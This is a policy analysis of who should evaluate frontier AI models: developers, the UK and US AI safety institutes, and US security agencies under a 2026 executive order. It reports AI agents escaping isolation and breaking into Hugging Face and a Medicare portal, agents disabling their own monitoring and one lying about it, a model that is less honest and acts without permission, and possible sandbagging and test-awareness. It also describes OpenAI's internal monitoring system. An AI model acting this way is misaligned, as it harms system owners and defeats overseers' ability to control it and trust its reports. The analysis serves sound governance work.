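Outside readers have also criticised how little the frameworks promise. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a critique of the 2025 version, says the document "isn't much of a commitment" because OpenAI does not state how confident it must be that its safeguards work. *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, a review that welcomes most of Google's changes, still finds that the company relies on internal judgement with limited accountability to outsiders.

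### Why developers might be the right owners

Developers can test a model months before anyone else sees it, which matters because harm can start before release. During an internal hacking test in the summer of 2026, OpenAI's models, running with reduced safeguards, got past the controls meant to isolate them. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* reports that they compromised parts of the company's own research systems and then those of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, which nobody had told them to attack. An outside tester who receives a finished model shortly before launch is too late to prevent this kind of accident.

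OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes a two-week pause in some training, an alignment test that a model must pass before staff may use it internally, and a new monitoring system. Detectors read the model's internal activity at every step as it writes, and pass anything suspicious to more powerful automated investigators. If these find a likely breach of a critical security boundary, staff should stop the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that it is a false alarm. The monitoring adds about 20% to the computing power needed for the activity it monitors. An outside body would practically have to work inside the company to run this system.

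Developers also know things about their models that outsiders would struggle to find out. Anthropic's models would reach one of its thresholds for automated research if they could replace all of its research scientists and engineers at no more than five times the cost. Only Anthropic has the staff records and daily experience to judge whether they could.

However, a company with early access may not use it well. Before the Hugging Face break-in, OpenAI focused its monitoring on the work it considered riskiest and did not monitor every training run in which a model used tools. Google's framework requires the company to judge the remaining hacking risk before it releases a model outside the company, but not before its own staff use the model.

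### When developers held models back

Anthropic restricted access to Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026 because it had found a leap in the model's hacking ability. A programme called Project Glasswing gave selected organisations access so that they could secure their own software. A US executive order on powerful cyber models followed.

Sceptics could reasonably ask whether Anthropic's warning was partly advertising, since calling a model too dangerous to release implies that it is very capable. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, reviewed the public evidence in *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (June 2026). It found a real jump in the ability to exploit software flaws, about seven months ahead of the previous trend, but the practical gain in finding flaws was unclear. AISI's cyber range results also support the finding on exploitation. So Anthropic was right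 about the most alarming part of its claim, and outsiders could confirm that part within about two months.

The GPT-6.1 Astra case is stronger evidence for developers, because the company gave up a product it had been about to sell. OpenAI had planned to launch the model in October 2026 but cancelled the release in September after its own alignment tests. Zeff (2026), in *OpenAI Scraps Release of New AI Model Over Safety Concerns*, reported that the model was better than its predecessors at finishing difficult tasks alone, but less honest with users about what it had done and more likely to go ahead without asking permission, sometimes using outside tools when this might be unsafe. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, told reporters that the model "didn't quite meet the bar" (Beaumont, 2026, *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns*). The announcement came the day before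 AI executives were due to meet President Trump, so good publicity may have played some part, but it is hard to see that as the main motive when OpenAI gave up a finished model.

Neither decision followed from a published threshold. Anthropic's policy has no threshold for hacking, even in the version that took effect three months after the company restricted Mythos Preview. OpenAI's 2025 framework has none for honesty or for staying within a task. Both companies deserve credit for doing more than their frameworks required, but because they acted at their own discretion, they may decide differently next time.

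OpenAI's earlier decision on GPT-6 Astra was a better test of a written threshold. On 7 August 2026 the company announced that it could not rule out critical cyber capabilities, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026). On 1 September it confirmed that Astra was Critical. OpenAI could have argued that the browser and operating system Astra had broken into were not yet the "many" systems its definition requires, but it chose the more cautious reading. In the same announcement, 25 days after the first warning, it judged that its safeguards were good enough for release. That may have been long enough, but OpenAI had written the threshold, designed the safeguards and assessed both the model and the safeguards itself, and nobody outside the company had to agree.

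### What developers missed, and what they reported late

OpenAI's tests made GPT-6 Astra look safer than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. After the Hugging Face break-in, OpenAI staff took the hardest tasks from the evaluation that had gone wrong and added honeypots, tempting targets that a well-behaved model would leave alone. Sol, without its usual safeguards, went after them in 56% of tests. Astra never did, and OpenAI called it "our most aligned model to date". But in AISI's simulations of supply-chain attacks, Sol looked safer than Astra.

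Both results could be right. OpenAI's evidence mostly concerns explicit restrictions and situations resembling the Hugging Face break-in. AISI left the limits of the task vaguer, and Astra attacked much less often once AISI spelled them out. But OpenAI had modelled its honeypots on its last accident, and AISI, which had different ideas about what to test, found a problem that those honeypots could not have revealed. This would be a reason for outside testing even if every developer were honest.

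Fortune's *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (October 2026) reported that by 16 October OpenAI had published 19 cases of its agents misbehaving, most of them from May or June. Four days later the company described two more recent cases, in which agents had taken routine instructions as permission to weaken its safety monitoring, and one of the agents then falsely denied doing so. ABC News, in *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (October 2026), quoted OpenAI's suggestion that this might be "benign" over-persistence, though the company acknowledged that it had no satisfying explanation.

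In the most serious delay, the Australian government did not learn until September 2026 that an OpenAI agent had breached a data portal in June. The portal belonged to Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. The prime minister considered the direct effects minor but the incident "completely unacceptable", according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (November 2026). Three months is too long, whether OpenAI was slow to notice the breach or slow to report it. The owner of a breached system needs to know within days so that it can check what the intruder took and fix the vulnerability.

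OpenAI deserves some credit for publishing these cases, and a developer that publishes nothing may have just as many. But the public learns about incidents inside a company only when the company finds and decides to share them. Outsiders therefore have no good way to tell whether a list of 19 cases means that OpenAI's agents misbehave unusually often or that OpenAI is unusually open.

### The conflict of interest

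A developer that finds a dangerous capability may have to delay a product, spend more on safeguards or lose customers to a rival. The people who make the final decision are responsible for the company's revenue as well as its safety. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reported that both OpenAI and Anthropic were preparing to sell shares to the public in August 2026, when OpenAI paused some of its work and Anthropic insisted that it had no need to slow down. Anthropic bars outside organisations from reviewing it if they have a financial interest in the company, a standard its own chief executive could hardly meet.

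Money can also affect testing before a release decision, through how a company staffs and organises its teams. The Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded its Preparedness team, which assessed catastrophic risks, at the end of July, a few weeks after the Hugging Face break-in. OpenAI denied this. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI preparedness team*, notes that in both accounts separate leaders are now responsible for cyber, for biology and chemistry, and for AI self-improvement, and that OpenAI adds that they all report to Jain. If that is the whole structure, nobody below Jain is obviously responsible for deception and self-copying.

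Competition makes the conflict worse. In 2025 OpenAI said it would consider releasing a critical-risk model if a rival had already released a similar one (Fortune, 2025). Google also takes rivals' models into account when it judges whether a risk is acceptable. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* notes that Anthropic once promised to pause development if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before reaching the next level of capability. Anthropic rewrote that policy in February 2026. It now separates what it will do on its own from what it thinks the whole industry should do, and it will not commit to the industry-wide measures alone. It argues that if careful companies stop while others continue, the least careful ones will set the pace.

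That argument may well be correct, but it means that a developer's threshold can change when a competitor's model changes, even though the developer's own model is just as dangerous as before.

Developers can reasonably answer the charge of bias by pointing out that a disaster caused by their own model would hurt them badly, and that in 2026 they made sacrifices to avoid one, including pausing training and abandoning a release. They have also added internal checks. Anthropic lets staff report breaches of its policy anonymously and commissions a yearly outside review of whether it followed its procedures. *Managing frontier AI risk*, which OpenAI published in November, describes separate precautions for research, for use by its own staff and for public release. An outside check can also support a developer's conclusion. In October 2026, METR tentatively agreed with Anthropic that the risk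 from misalignment in Anthropic's models was low, though it found the supporting evidence inadequate.

These are good reasons to believe that developers test seriously, but weaker reasons to let them decide alone, because the public can see when a company holds back a model but not when it explains away a worrying result. Developers do not really ask to decide alone either. OpenAI wants governments to strengthen public institutions' ability to evaluate models before release. Anthropic thinks it would probably be best for third parties to decide which developers must argue that their systems are safe and whether those arguments are adequate.

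### Boeing and the 737 MAX

American aviation has long let manufacturers check their own products. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) must certify that a new aircraft design meets its safety rules, but it delegates much of the checking to the manufacturer's employees, who act on the agency's behalf. It does so because the manufacturer has the engineers and knows the design.

Two Boeing 737 MAX airliners crashed in October 2018 and March 2019, killing 346 people. In both crashes, a false reading from a single sensor caused a flight-control system called MCAS to push the nose down repeatedly. Boeing had made MCAS more powerful during development, and the US transport department's inspector general reported in 2020 that key FAA certification engineers had not known of the change. A congressional investigation the same year cited a 2016 internal Boeing survey of employees who did certification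 work delegated by the FAA. Of those who responded, 39% had perceived potential undue pressure.

The testers who can delay an AI model work for the company that wants to sell it, as Boeing's did, and governments depend on the developer's expertise because they have too little of their own. Much as Boeing made a late change to MCAS, developers keep training and adjusting a model after they first test it. Under Google's framework, the company decides whether a new version has changed enough to need another full assessment.

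But the FAA was in a much better position than anyone who oversees AI. Boeing's employees were checking the aircraft against rules that the FAA had written, whereas AI developers write their own thresholds. Under FAA guidance, a failure that would destroy an airliner should also occur no more than about once in a billion flight hours. Engineers can argue for a figure like that by combining the known failure rates of many parts. Nobody can divide a frontier model into parts this way, and testers cannot run nearly enough trials to establish such a figure directly. A model may also recognise that it is being tested and behave better, which an aircraft cannot do. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* calls rigorous safety cases an "aspirational north star" and acknowledges how hard it will be to match aviation.

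The comparison with aviation fails again after an accident. A plane crash is public, investigators recover the flight recorders, and regulators can ground every aircraft of the type, as they did with the 737 MAX in March 2019. But an AI agent can break into a government database without the government noticing for three months, and no one can withdraw a model once its weights have leaked.

Congress kept delegation after the crashes but changed its terms. A law passed in December 2020 gave the FAA a say over which individual employees may act on its behalf, prohibited companies from interfering with their work, and required manufacturers to disclose more about safety-critical systems. Frontier AI could have a similar arrangement, with developers still running the early tests and an outside body setting the thresholds and checking the results. The FAA could tighten its terms because it had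 the power to refuse Boeing a certificate. No American agency certifies frontier models, so no agency gave developers the power to judge their own tests, and none could take it away.

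## AI safety institutes as evaluators

A government without the power to certify frontier models can still ask developers to let it test them. Since late 2023, the European Union and more than a dozen countries have set up AI safety institutes, most of which can test models only with the developer's permission. The British and American institutes have done the most testing, with very different levels of funding and political support.

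### The British and American institutes

Rishi Sunak's government launched the UK's AI Safety Institute at a summit at Bletchley Park in November 2023. Google, OpenAI, Microsoft and Anthropic promised to let the institute test their latest models before release. By the following February, it had two dozen researchers (AI Safety Institute, 2024). The AI Security Institute's *Our fourth progress report* announced the first published results that May. They came from tests of models already on the market, which covered hacking, chemistry and biology, safeguards, and autonomous systems.

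The UK's Labour government renamed the AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute (AISI) on 14 February 2025 and kept it inside the science department. AISI says it now has more than 100 technical staff. The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026) describes them as coming from British intelligence agencies, universities and technology companies.

The American institute has had a more difficult history. It grew out of an executive order that President Biden signed in October 2023, and it is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the Commerce Department's measurement and standards agency. OpenAI and Anthropic signed agreements with it in August 2024. In June 2025 the Trump administration remade it as the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), with a new emphasis on standards, security testing and competitiveness, according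 to the online guide *AI Safety Institutes*.

CAISI kept testing and has completed more than 40 evaluations, though many people expected it to turn from safety to speeding up AI. It has also evaluated models from the Chinese company DeepSeek. Anyone can download those models' weights, so CAISI did not need the company's permission.

On 5 May 2026 the Commerce Department announced new agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI that allow CAISI to evaluate models before and after release and to do related research. Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* reported that officials had also renegotiated existing agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic to fit the Commerce secretary's directives and President Trump's AI action plan.

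CAISI has had trouble keeping a director. Collin Burns, who had worked at Anthropic, became director in April 2026 and held the job for four days. The next director, Chris Fall, resigned within months. In November the head of NIST was still filling in, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026). By then the administration had again changed CAISI's name, to the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI).

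| | UK AISI | US CAISI |
|---|---|---|
| Place in government | Department for Science, Innovation and Technology | NIST, in the Commerce Department |
| Yearly budget | About $80 million | $10 million |
| Staff | More than 100 technical staff | Small, with recent departures |
| Remit | Risks from advanced AI to national security and public safety | Standards, security testing and competitiveness |
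| Cyber-offence uplift | Tests it | Tests it |
| Autonomous replication | Tests it | Little published |
| Deception | Tests it | Little published |
| Situational awareness | Tests it, less systematically | Little published |
| Power to demand a model or stop a release | None | None |

CAISI may test more than the table shows, because it stopped publishing its evaluations in 2026. It still publishes guidance. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026) is a draft from November, open for public comment until February. "SI" stands for super intelligence, the president's preferred term for AI.

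The difference in funding probably matters more than the difference in remit. If a specialist costs $200,000 a year in pay and overheads, fifty specialists would use up CAISI's budget and leave nothing for computing. Even with capable staff, CAISI would struggle to afford the elaborate simulated networks and long agent runs that AISI uses.

Other countries have mostly chosen something more modest. Japan's institute sits inside an existing information technology agency and has worked mainly on guidance, including how to evaluate and red-team AI systems. Singapore gave the role to a research centre at one of its universities. Australia's institute and AISI agreed in May 2026 to work together on good testing practice and share research findings. This kind of cooperation is likely to be more useful to a small country than building its own cyber ranges.

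### From agreement to report

An evaluation of an unreleased model usually rests on a memorandum of understanding, a written statement of intent that neither side can normally enforce in court. The AI Security Institute's *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems* reports that in the institute's first year, staff designed the tests before they received the model and drafted the report with gaps for the results. They did this because a launch was often close, which would leave no time to check the work later. Preparing this way also makes it harder for a tester to choose afterwards which results to emphasise.

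A leak from pre-release testing could expose a company's unreleased product or help criminals get round its safeguards. The institute therefore gave each company and each test a code name, and only people on a named list could work on a given test.

The developer then gives the institute access, usually through an application programming interface (API), which lets testers send prompts to the model while it stays on the company's computers. The institute asks for both the version the public will use, which the developer has trained to refuse harmful requests, and a "helpful-only" version without that training, which shows what the model could do for someone who got past the refusals. The institute also wants to switch separate filters on and off, give the model extra training, and talk to the company's own testers. It would like a guarantee that the company will not log its prompts, since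 the developer could train its next model on them.

The institute's own staff run the tests. In 2024 they were piloting three tiers:

- Light: automated tests across many areas. Running them takes a few days, and the whole process, including checks and reporting, takes one to two weeks.
- Standard: one to two weeks of work by hand to draw out the model's abilities, with some testing by outside experts in the hazard.
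- Elevated: several weeks of intensive expert testing, sometimes including an uplift study with human participants.

A worrying or surprising result in one tier of tests triggers the next tier. This saves effort, but a dangerous model that scores low on the quick tests may never reach the slow ones. The institute acknowledged that it did not yet know how often this would happen.

Running all three tiers in sequence would take a month or more, and developers do not always allow that long. METR (2026), the independent evaluator, had 10 business days of API access to Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.1 before its release. An institute given the same time could finish the light tier and perhaps the standard one. To gain time, AISI has considered doing most of its testing on a "proxy", an earlier model similar to the one to be released. But nobody has worked out how similar the two models must be for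 results from one to apply to the other.

The developer sees the testers' findings before release and can fix the problems. "They try to fix it, report something back to us," Davies, a computer scientist at AISI, told The Star. Before OpenAI released GPT-5 in 2025, AISI found more than a dozen weaknesses that could have helped users develop biological weapons, and OpenAI fixed them all, according to an article published by the think tank CEPA.

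AISI also briefs policymakers, but it tells the public less. It names the model in only some of its published results. All Tech Is Human's *The Global Landscape of AI Safety Institutes* notes that AISI keeps some of its methods confidential to stop developers from gaming the tests.

A developer is free to ignore AISI's findings. AISI does not certify any model as safe, and after its first year it argued that the science was too immature for certification. The supply-chain simulations it ran before GPT-6 Astra's release produced some of the most troubling results any tester has published. OpenAI may have changed something in response, but AISI could not have forced it to delay the release.

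### Why a government would want its own testers

An institute makes no money when a model passes, so it can look for risks that developers have less reason to investigate. For example, AISI built a set of tests for autonomous replication, though none of the three largest developers has its own threshold for it. An institute can also use secret government information about attackers.

An institute can also compare models from different companies. AISI has given the same tasks to models from OpenAI and Anthropic, with the filters off, and counted how often each one misbehaved. A developer can buy ordinary access to a rival's public model, but it is unlikely to get an unreleased version or one without safeguards. If every company tests only its own models, nobody can tell whether a bad result comes from one company's training or from a problem with all frontier models.

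Government testing is useful only if the testers are good enough, and in 2023 it was reasonable to worry that they would not be. Herbie Bradley, who helped set up AISI, credits its success to early political will, freedom to operate, funding and talented staff. When Anthropic restricted access to Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026, AISI was the only tester outside the United States to receive the model, and it published an evaluation within a week. Both points come from a CEPA article written by a Google Public Policy Fellow, and Google is one of the companies AISI tests. However, AISI's published results support the article's favorable assessment of its skill.

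AI safety institutes are free from commercial interests, but they are not fully independent because they depend on developers for continued access to models. An institute that embarrassed a company could lose access to that company's next model. Many institute staff have worked for the companies they test, and some will presumably do so again. AISI's publications are the best evidence that these ties have not made it timid. It named GPT-6 Astra when reporting the model's attacks, and it described in detail how its own test agents had targeted real people. It may still have softened or withheld other findings, and outsiders cannot check.

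### Testing without powers

The Ada Lovelace Institute has argued against this arrangement since May 2024. It supports public testing of AI and wants more of it, but says that an institute with AISI's methods and powers cannot assure anyone that AI is safe.

Part of the Ada Lovelace Institute's complaint concerned access. Six months after the promises at Bletchley Park, three of the four main developers had not provided their latest models before release, according to news reports. When developers did grant access, it was usually through an API and did not include the training data. Without that data, the institute argued, testers struggle to judge what unexpected abilities a model might have. Access improved a good deal over the next two years, and AISI now has agreements with OpenAI, Microsoft, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. These companies have become more willing to cooperate, but they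 are no more obliged to than before.

Another objection is that the model an institute tests may not be the model people use. A company could, deliberately or not, submit one version and sell another, and even small changes to a product can alter its behaviour unpredictably or override its safety features. This objection applies fully to the four cross-sector capabilities. For example, a model that cannot copy itself when tested may be able to after its developer connects it to new software tools.

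AISI has proposed testing a model again whenever its developer makes a significant update, adds tools such as web search, or lets customers train it further, and whenever outside researchers find a new way to draw out its abilities. This would deal with most of the problem, but the developer would have to tell AISI about each change it made and agree to each new round of testing.

The best-known part of the critique is that testing a model apart from its uses reveals little about a product's safety. The argument rests on a contrast with medicine. A regulator assessing a cancer drug can weigh the benefits against the harms because it knows roughly who will take the drug and for what, whereas nobody knows this about a general-purpose model. The Ada Lovelace Institute therefore wanted AISI to work with sector regulators on tests of particular products, and suggested starting with those the British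 government was trying out.

AISI has conceded that outside factors affect risk and that testing a model alone makes the risk difficult to assess. It therefore maps the steps that lead from a capability to a harm and designs tests around them. To assess the risk from an inexperienced attacker, for example, testers can use prompts recorded from people with little experience. This gives the tests some context, but only about misuse, so they would not show how a tired nurse might misread a symptom adviser's output.

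Context matters less for hacking and self-copying, where the more serious objection is that an institute has no power to act on what it finds. The Ada Lovelace Institute argued that testing means little unless somebody can block a release or attach conditions to it. OpenAI made the GPT-5 fixes without being ordered to, which suggests that this claim is too strong. But the fixes were presumably a small burden compared with the scandal they prevented. A company would find it much harder to act voluntarily on a finding that called for months of delay.

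In July 2026, the Ada Lovelace Institute described AISI's technical ability as world-class but found the body cut off from regulatory action; it called for a dedicated regulator that could compel access and set conditions for release, as MLex's *UK AI model testing leaves regulatory enforcement gap, says top research group* (2026) reported. The institute had estimated in 2024 that established safety regulators typically cost more than £100 million a year to run, which is well above AISI's budget.

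Institutes are also easy for politicians to reshape. A minister can redirect one with a press release, whereas taking medical devices away from the FDA would require an act of Congress. In 2024 AISI had a team studying effects on society, including whether models can manipulate people's beliefs. When ministers renamed the institute the following year, they announced that it would not focus on bias or freedom of speech. The American changes went further, affecting agreements with developers as well as the name.

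CAISI's independence came into question in the autumn of 2026. Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) relayed a report that three senior CAISI officials would move to the White House and answer to Michael Kratsios, the president's science and technology policy chief, and Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director. Critics told the Associated Press that the White House might alter or mute findings to please the industry. Others thought that being closer to the president could bring CAISI more influence and perhaps more money. Both could happen, and a better-funded institute that could not publish unwelcome results would serve the public poorly.

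### The dispute over British access

Britain had some warning that it could lose access. In June 2026 the US Commerce Department required Anthropic to obtain licences before releasing its two most advanced models to any foreign person. The company could not separate foreign users from American ones at short notice, so it switched the models off for everyone until the government lifted the controls on 1 July, according to the University of Surrey. That same month a House of Commons committee warned that Britain might not be able to rely even on its allies for access, according to Oxford Martin School's *Oxford researchers warn Parliament that the UK cannot rely on access* (2026).

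In September Anthropic released Claude Mythos 5.1 to some American organisations without giving it to AISI. According to *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body* (Kelly, 2026), this was the first time the institute had missed the pre-release tests of an Anthropic model. METR, a private American organisation, did get access, but it examined the model's ability to do AI research, so its tests did not replace AISI's work on hacking.

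The reason became clearer later that month, when reports emerged that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to keep new models from AISI until the US government had tested them. The request came from Cairncross's office, according to *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* (Stan, 2026), and a British official confirmed it. Reuters' *White House Asks OpenAI, Anthropic To Hold Models From British Testers* (2026) explained that the administration wanted to make sure American systems were secure before partners received the models.

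That concern has some basis. A model that finds unknown flaws in common software gives an advantage to whoever has it first, and every extra copy or connection is another thing to protect. AISI's own containment failure in July probably weakened its case. But Britain is one of America's closest intelligence partners, and AISI had more experience testing these models than almost anyone. Excluding AISI also removed a second opinion while CAISI had no permanent director.

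The administration reversed the request in October, according to a Telegraph report cited in The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models* (2026). On 12 October the British AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, announced that AISI would keep its early access. In Stan's *UK to keep testing OpenAI and Anthropic models before release* (2026), Narayan was "very confident" about testing the latest models but, when pressed on whether the deal would last, warned that a country relying on someone else's technology must be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome".

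AISI has since had at least some of that access. Its December results on GPT-6.2 Astra show that OpenAI gave it the new model with the cyber safeguards off. AISI announced the results after the model's public release, so they do not establish when testing began. Anthropic released Claude Mythos 5.2 in November, and the system card includes a METR report on the model's capabilities (Mowshowitz, 2026, *Fable and Mythos 5.2*). It is uncertain whether AISI also tested that model before release.

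A British law might not have prevented the dispute. The Ada Lovelace Institute suggested in 2024 that Britain could make access a condition of doing business in a market of nearly 70 million people. But Anthropic was not offering Mythos 5.1 in Britain, and a company can usually satisfy such a condition by keeping a model out of the country. Britain might have more leverage over Google DeepMind, which is headquartered in London. The American government, which spends $10 million a year on its own institute, is best placed to compel access from OpenAI and Anthropic.

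## Security agencies as owners of cyber testing

The American government's security agencies have most of its experience in attacking and defending computer networks. The National Security Agency (NSA), part of the Defense Department, intercepts foreign communications and protects the government's most sensitive systems. The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), part of the Department of Homeland Security, helps civilian agencies and critical infrastructure operators defend their systems. In June 2026 President Trump gave both agencies a leading part in testing how well frontier models can hack.

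### Executive Order 14409, step by step

Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), on 2 June, about two months after Anthropic restricted Claude Mythos Preview. The order gave three officials 60 days to set up a testing scheme: the Treasury secretary, the defense secretary (acting through the NSA's director) and the homeland security secretary (acting through CISA's director). They had to consult the Commerce Department, which houses CAISI, but it had no leading role.

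Their first task was to build a classified benchmarking process that measures a model's "advanced cyber capabilities". They also had to set the threshold at which a model becomes a "covered frontier model", a term the order does not define. The NSA's director makes the decision and must consult the national cyber director (the White House's coordinator of cyber policy), the president's science adviser and the director of CISA, but does not need their agreement.

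Developers join the scheme voluntarily. A developer can ask the government whether a model it is still building meets the threshold. If the model does, the developer can give the government access to it for up to 30 days before releasing it to "other trusted partners". The order sets no minimum, so a developer could offer five days. It also sets no waiting period between the release to those partners and a public release.

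An earlier draft had allowed 90 days. The Brennan Center, an American law and policy institute, reports in *Trump’s Chaotic AI and Cybersecurity Policy* (2026) that Trump rejected that draft because he feared it would stifle innovation. Thirty days is still three weeks more than many outside testers get, and roughly what AISI would need to run all three of its testing tiers. But the same month has to cover any dispute over the results and any repairs, and the Brennan Center points out that nobody knows what happens if either is unfinished when the month ends.

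Trusted partners are organisations that receive a covered model early so they can secure their systems before attackers get anything similar. The developer and the government choose them together. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a briefing for members of Congress, gives critical infrastructure companies as an example. Another part of the order asks CISA to help rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities obtain cyber tools, including covered models where appropriate. The bank, the hospital and the power company that share a model might therefore all hope to become partners, but the order contains no criteria they could use to check whether they qualify.

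The order also bars reading its testing provisions as authority for mandatory licensing, preclearance or permits for new models. Its stated policy is not to hold back American companies with "overly burdensome regulation". Scott Kupor, who now helps lead the president's AI task force, argued against fixed rules in Curi (2026), *Inside Trump's new AI playbook*, because they would rest on what regulators know today and could be obsolete almost at once. There is also a legal reason. The Brennan Center notes that only Congress can create and fund an independent authority to test and perhaps license models.

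The drawback of a voluntary scheme is that a developer can stay out of it. The Congressional Research Service warned of gaps in coverage if major developers decline to take part, if the criteria for covered models are too narrow, or if the review is too short to find the risks.

### A threshold for hacking alone

A model that was mediocre at hacking would fall below the NSA's threshold even if it constantly deceived its testers or could tell every test from real use. The threshold partly covers autonomous replication, since a model can find somewhere to run by breaking into a computer. But a model could also earn money, pass an identity check and rent a server without hacking. AISI found models strongest at these early stages of replication.

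CAISI is the obvious federal body to test the rest. According to a House Science Committee hearing paper (2026), the Commerce secretary asked it to run unclassified evaluations of national security risks "such as cybersecurity, biosecurity, and chemical weapons". The phrase "such as" allows CAISI to examine deception and situational awareness but does not require it to.

A second directive, National Security Presidential Memorandum-11, helps a little. Trump signed it three days after the order, and it requires the AI systems that defence and intelligence bodies adopt to be reliable, steerable and controllable. An agency could hardly establish that without testing for deception, but it would have no reason to test a model it did not plan to use. Testing other models for deception is left to the developers, private evaluators and AISI. AISI can test American models only while American companies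 and the White House allow it.

This division of labour is a problem even for the cyber tests. A model that deliberately underperforms on the classified benchmark will escape designation, so the NSA can't trust its scores unless it tests for this behaviour, whether or not any agency is officially responsible for evaluating deception.

### Results kept from the public

On 9 June the Wall Street Journal reported that the White House had told CAISI to stop publishing its model test results. Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*, which summarises that report, names the national cyber director, Sean Cairncross, as one of the officials who gave the instruction. Cairncross's office later asked OpenAI and Anthropic to hold models back from AISI.

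Senator Ted Budd, a North Carolina Republican, objected in a letter of 26 June (Office of Senator Budd, 2026). He argued that public findings help outside researchers and benchmark developers. He also pointed out that CAISI had exposed serious security weaknesses in DeepSeek's models, so that American businesses could avoid those models. Budd called the NSA's expertise world-class and wanted it to work with CAISI. He asked the White House to let CAISI publish "to the extent possible".

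His DeepSeek example is hard to rebut. Anyone can download those models and look for the same weaknesses, so keeping quiet about them protects very little. The White House has a better case for secrecy about an unreleased American model, because details of what it can attack might help criminals and foreign governments prepare. But an instruction covering all of CAISI's evaluations treats the two situations alike.

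The officials met their 1 August deadline for the new framework. Constantin (2026), in *The White House says its AI framework is done*, reported that the benchmarks and thresholds were classified, and that the White House would not release the framework itself even though it was unclassified. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic had reviewed a draft. The White House would not say when companies would start using the framework.

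Later that month the NSA's deputy director said the agency wanted access to "all" AI models, without naming the companies taking part (DiMolfetta, 2026, *NSA wants access to ‘all’ AI models, top official says*). This goes further than the order, which offers the government a month with covered models only. Wider access makes technical sense because the NSA cannot know which models pass its threshold until it has tested them. A spy agency may also have other reasons to want every frontier model.

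Sources told Curi that by early October the government had reviewed leading models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. The Commerce Department was managing the reviews, although the order had given it only a consulting role. Perhaps Commerce deals with the companies while the NSA sets the threshold and runs the secret tests. The framework is unpublished, so outsiders cannot confirm how the agencies divide the work.

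### Deciding who may use a new model

On 12 June, the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security used its compulsory power over exports of sensitive technology to issue the order on foreign access that led Anthropic to switch off Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for everyone. Trump had signed an order disclaiming licensing ten days earlier, and the voluntary scheme did not yet exist. According to the Brennan Center, another company had apparently warned that foreign adversaries could get around the models' restrictions on finding software flaws.

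PBS News Hour's *Anthropic disables AI model after U.S. security directive* (2026) called the government's move unprecedented. The Congressional Research Service suggested that Congress consider how such actions affect companies' willingness to comply with the order.

The government also asked OpenAI to limit its newest models, including GPT-5.6, to trusted partners, and OpenAI did so in June. In July CNBC reported that the administration had begun to dictate which organisations could use the latest models. Until then Anthropic had chosen its own partners through Project Glasswing, and OpenAI through a similar programme called Daybreak. *The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models* (2026), ChinaTechNews' repost of the story, describes the launch that week of Gold Eagle, a clearinghouse through which government and industry would find and fix software flaws together.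 One of CNBC's sources expected Gold Eagle to give the White House the final say over who receives a new model.

A White House official denied this, telling CNBC that decisions on timing and scope "rest entirely with the companies". That may be legally correct, but every developer had just seen a competitor's best product become unavailable for more than two weeks, and had good reason to treat a request almost as an order. Anthropic was already in a dispute with the Defense Department, which had designated it a "supply chain risk" in February after it refused to drop limits on military uses of its models. A federal judge later found the designation unconstitutional. The Brennan Center mentions suspicions that this dispute influenced the June suspension, but the administration's allies deny that it did.

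The result has some of the force of licensing but lacks the protections of a licensing law, which would normally state its criteria in advance and let a rejected company appeal. Export controls are also a clumsy substitute for a testing law. They govern foreigners' access, so they do nothing about American criminals, and they do not require developers to submit models for testing.

Restrictions on American companies cannot stop similar abilities from spreading. In July the Chinese company Moonshot AI unveiled Kimi K3, which largely matched Fable and GPT-5.6. David Sacks, a venture capitalist who was the White House's AI adviser until March, called this "concerning" and warned that other countries would not follow American rules. Once the weights of a model like Kimi K3 are available, the NSA can test it without asking anyone, but it cannot delay the release.

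### The Super Intelligence Force

On 4 October Trump announced the "Super Intelligence Force", a task force to coordinate federal work on AI. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, leads it. Trump also named Kupor, who runs the government's personnel office; Andrew Ferguson, the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission; and Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer. ABC News' *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton to lead a new federal* (2026) reported that the members answer to the president and his chief of staff, Susie Wiles. They have 120 days to report on AI's risks and opportunities, and are also meant to prevent "overregulation", according to AFP's *White House AI Task Force Will Prevent 'Overregulation'* (2026).

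Trump did not ask the task force to test any models. At its first meeting, on 15 October, it commissioned a report from the president's council of science advisers on three kinds of risk. Gold (2026), in *White House’s AI task force gets to work*, lists them as cyber security and critical infrastructure, biosecurity and dual-use applications, and "model control and accountability". The last could include deception and self-copying, so it comes closest to covering what the NSA's threshold leaves out. Sacks, one of the administration's leading sceptics of regulation, is leading the study.

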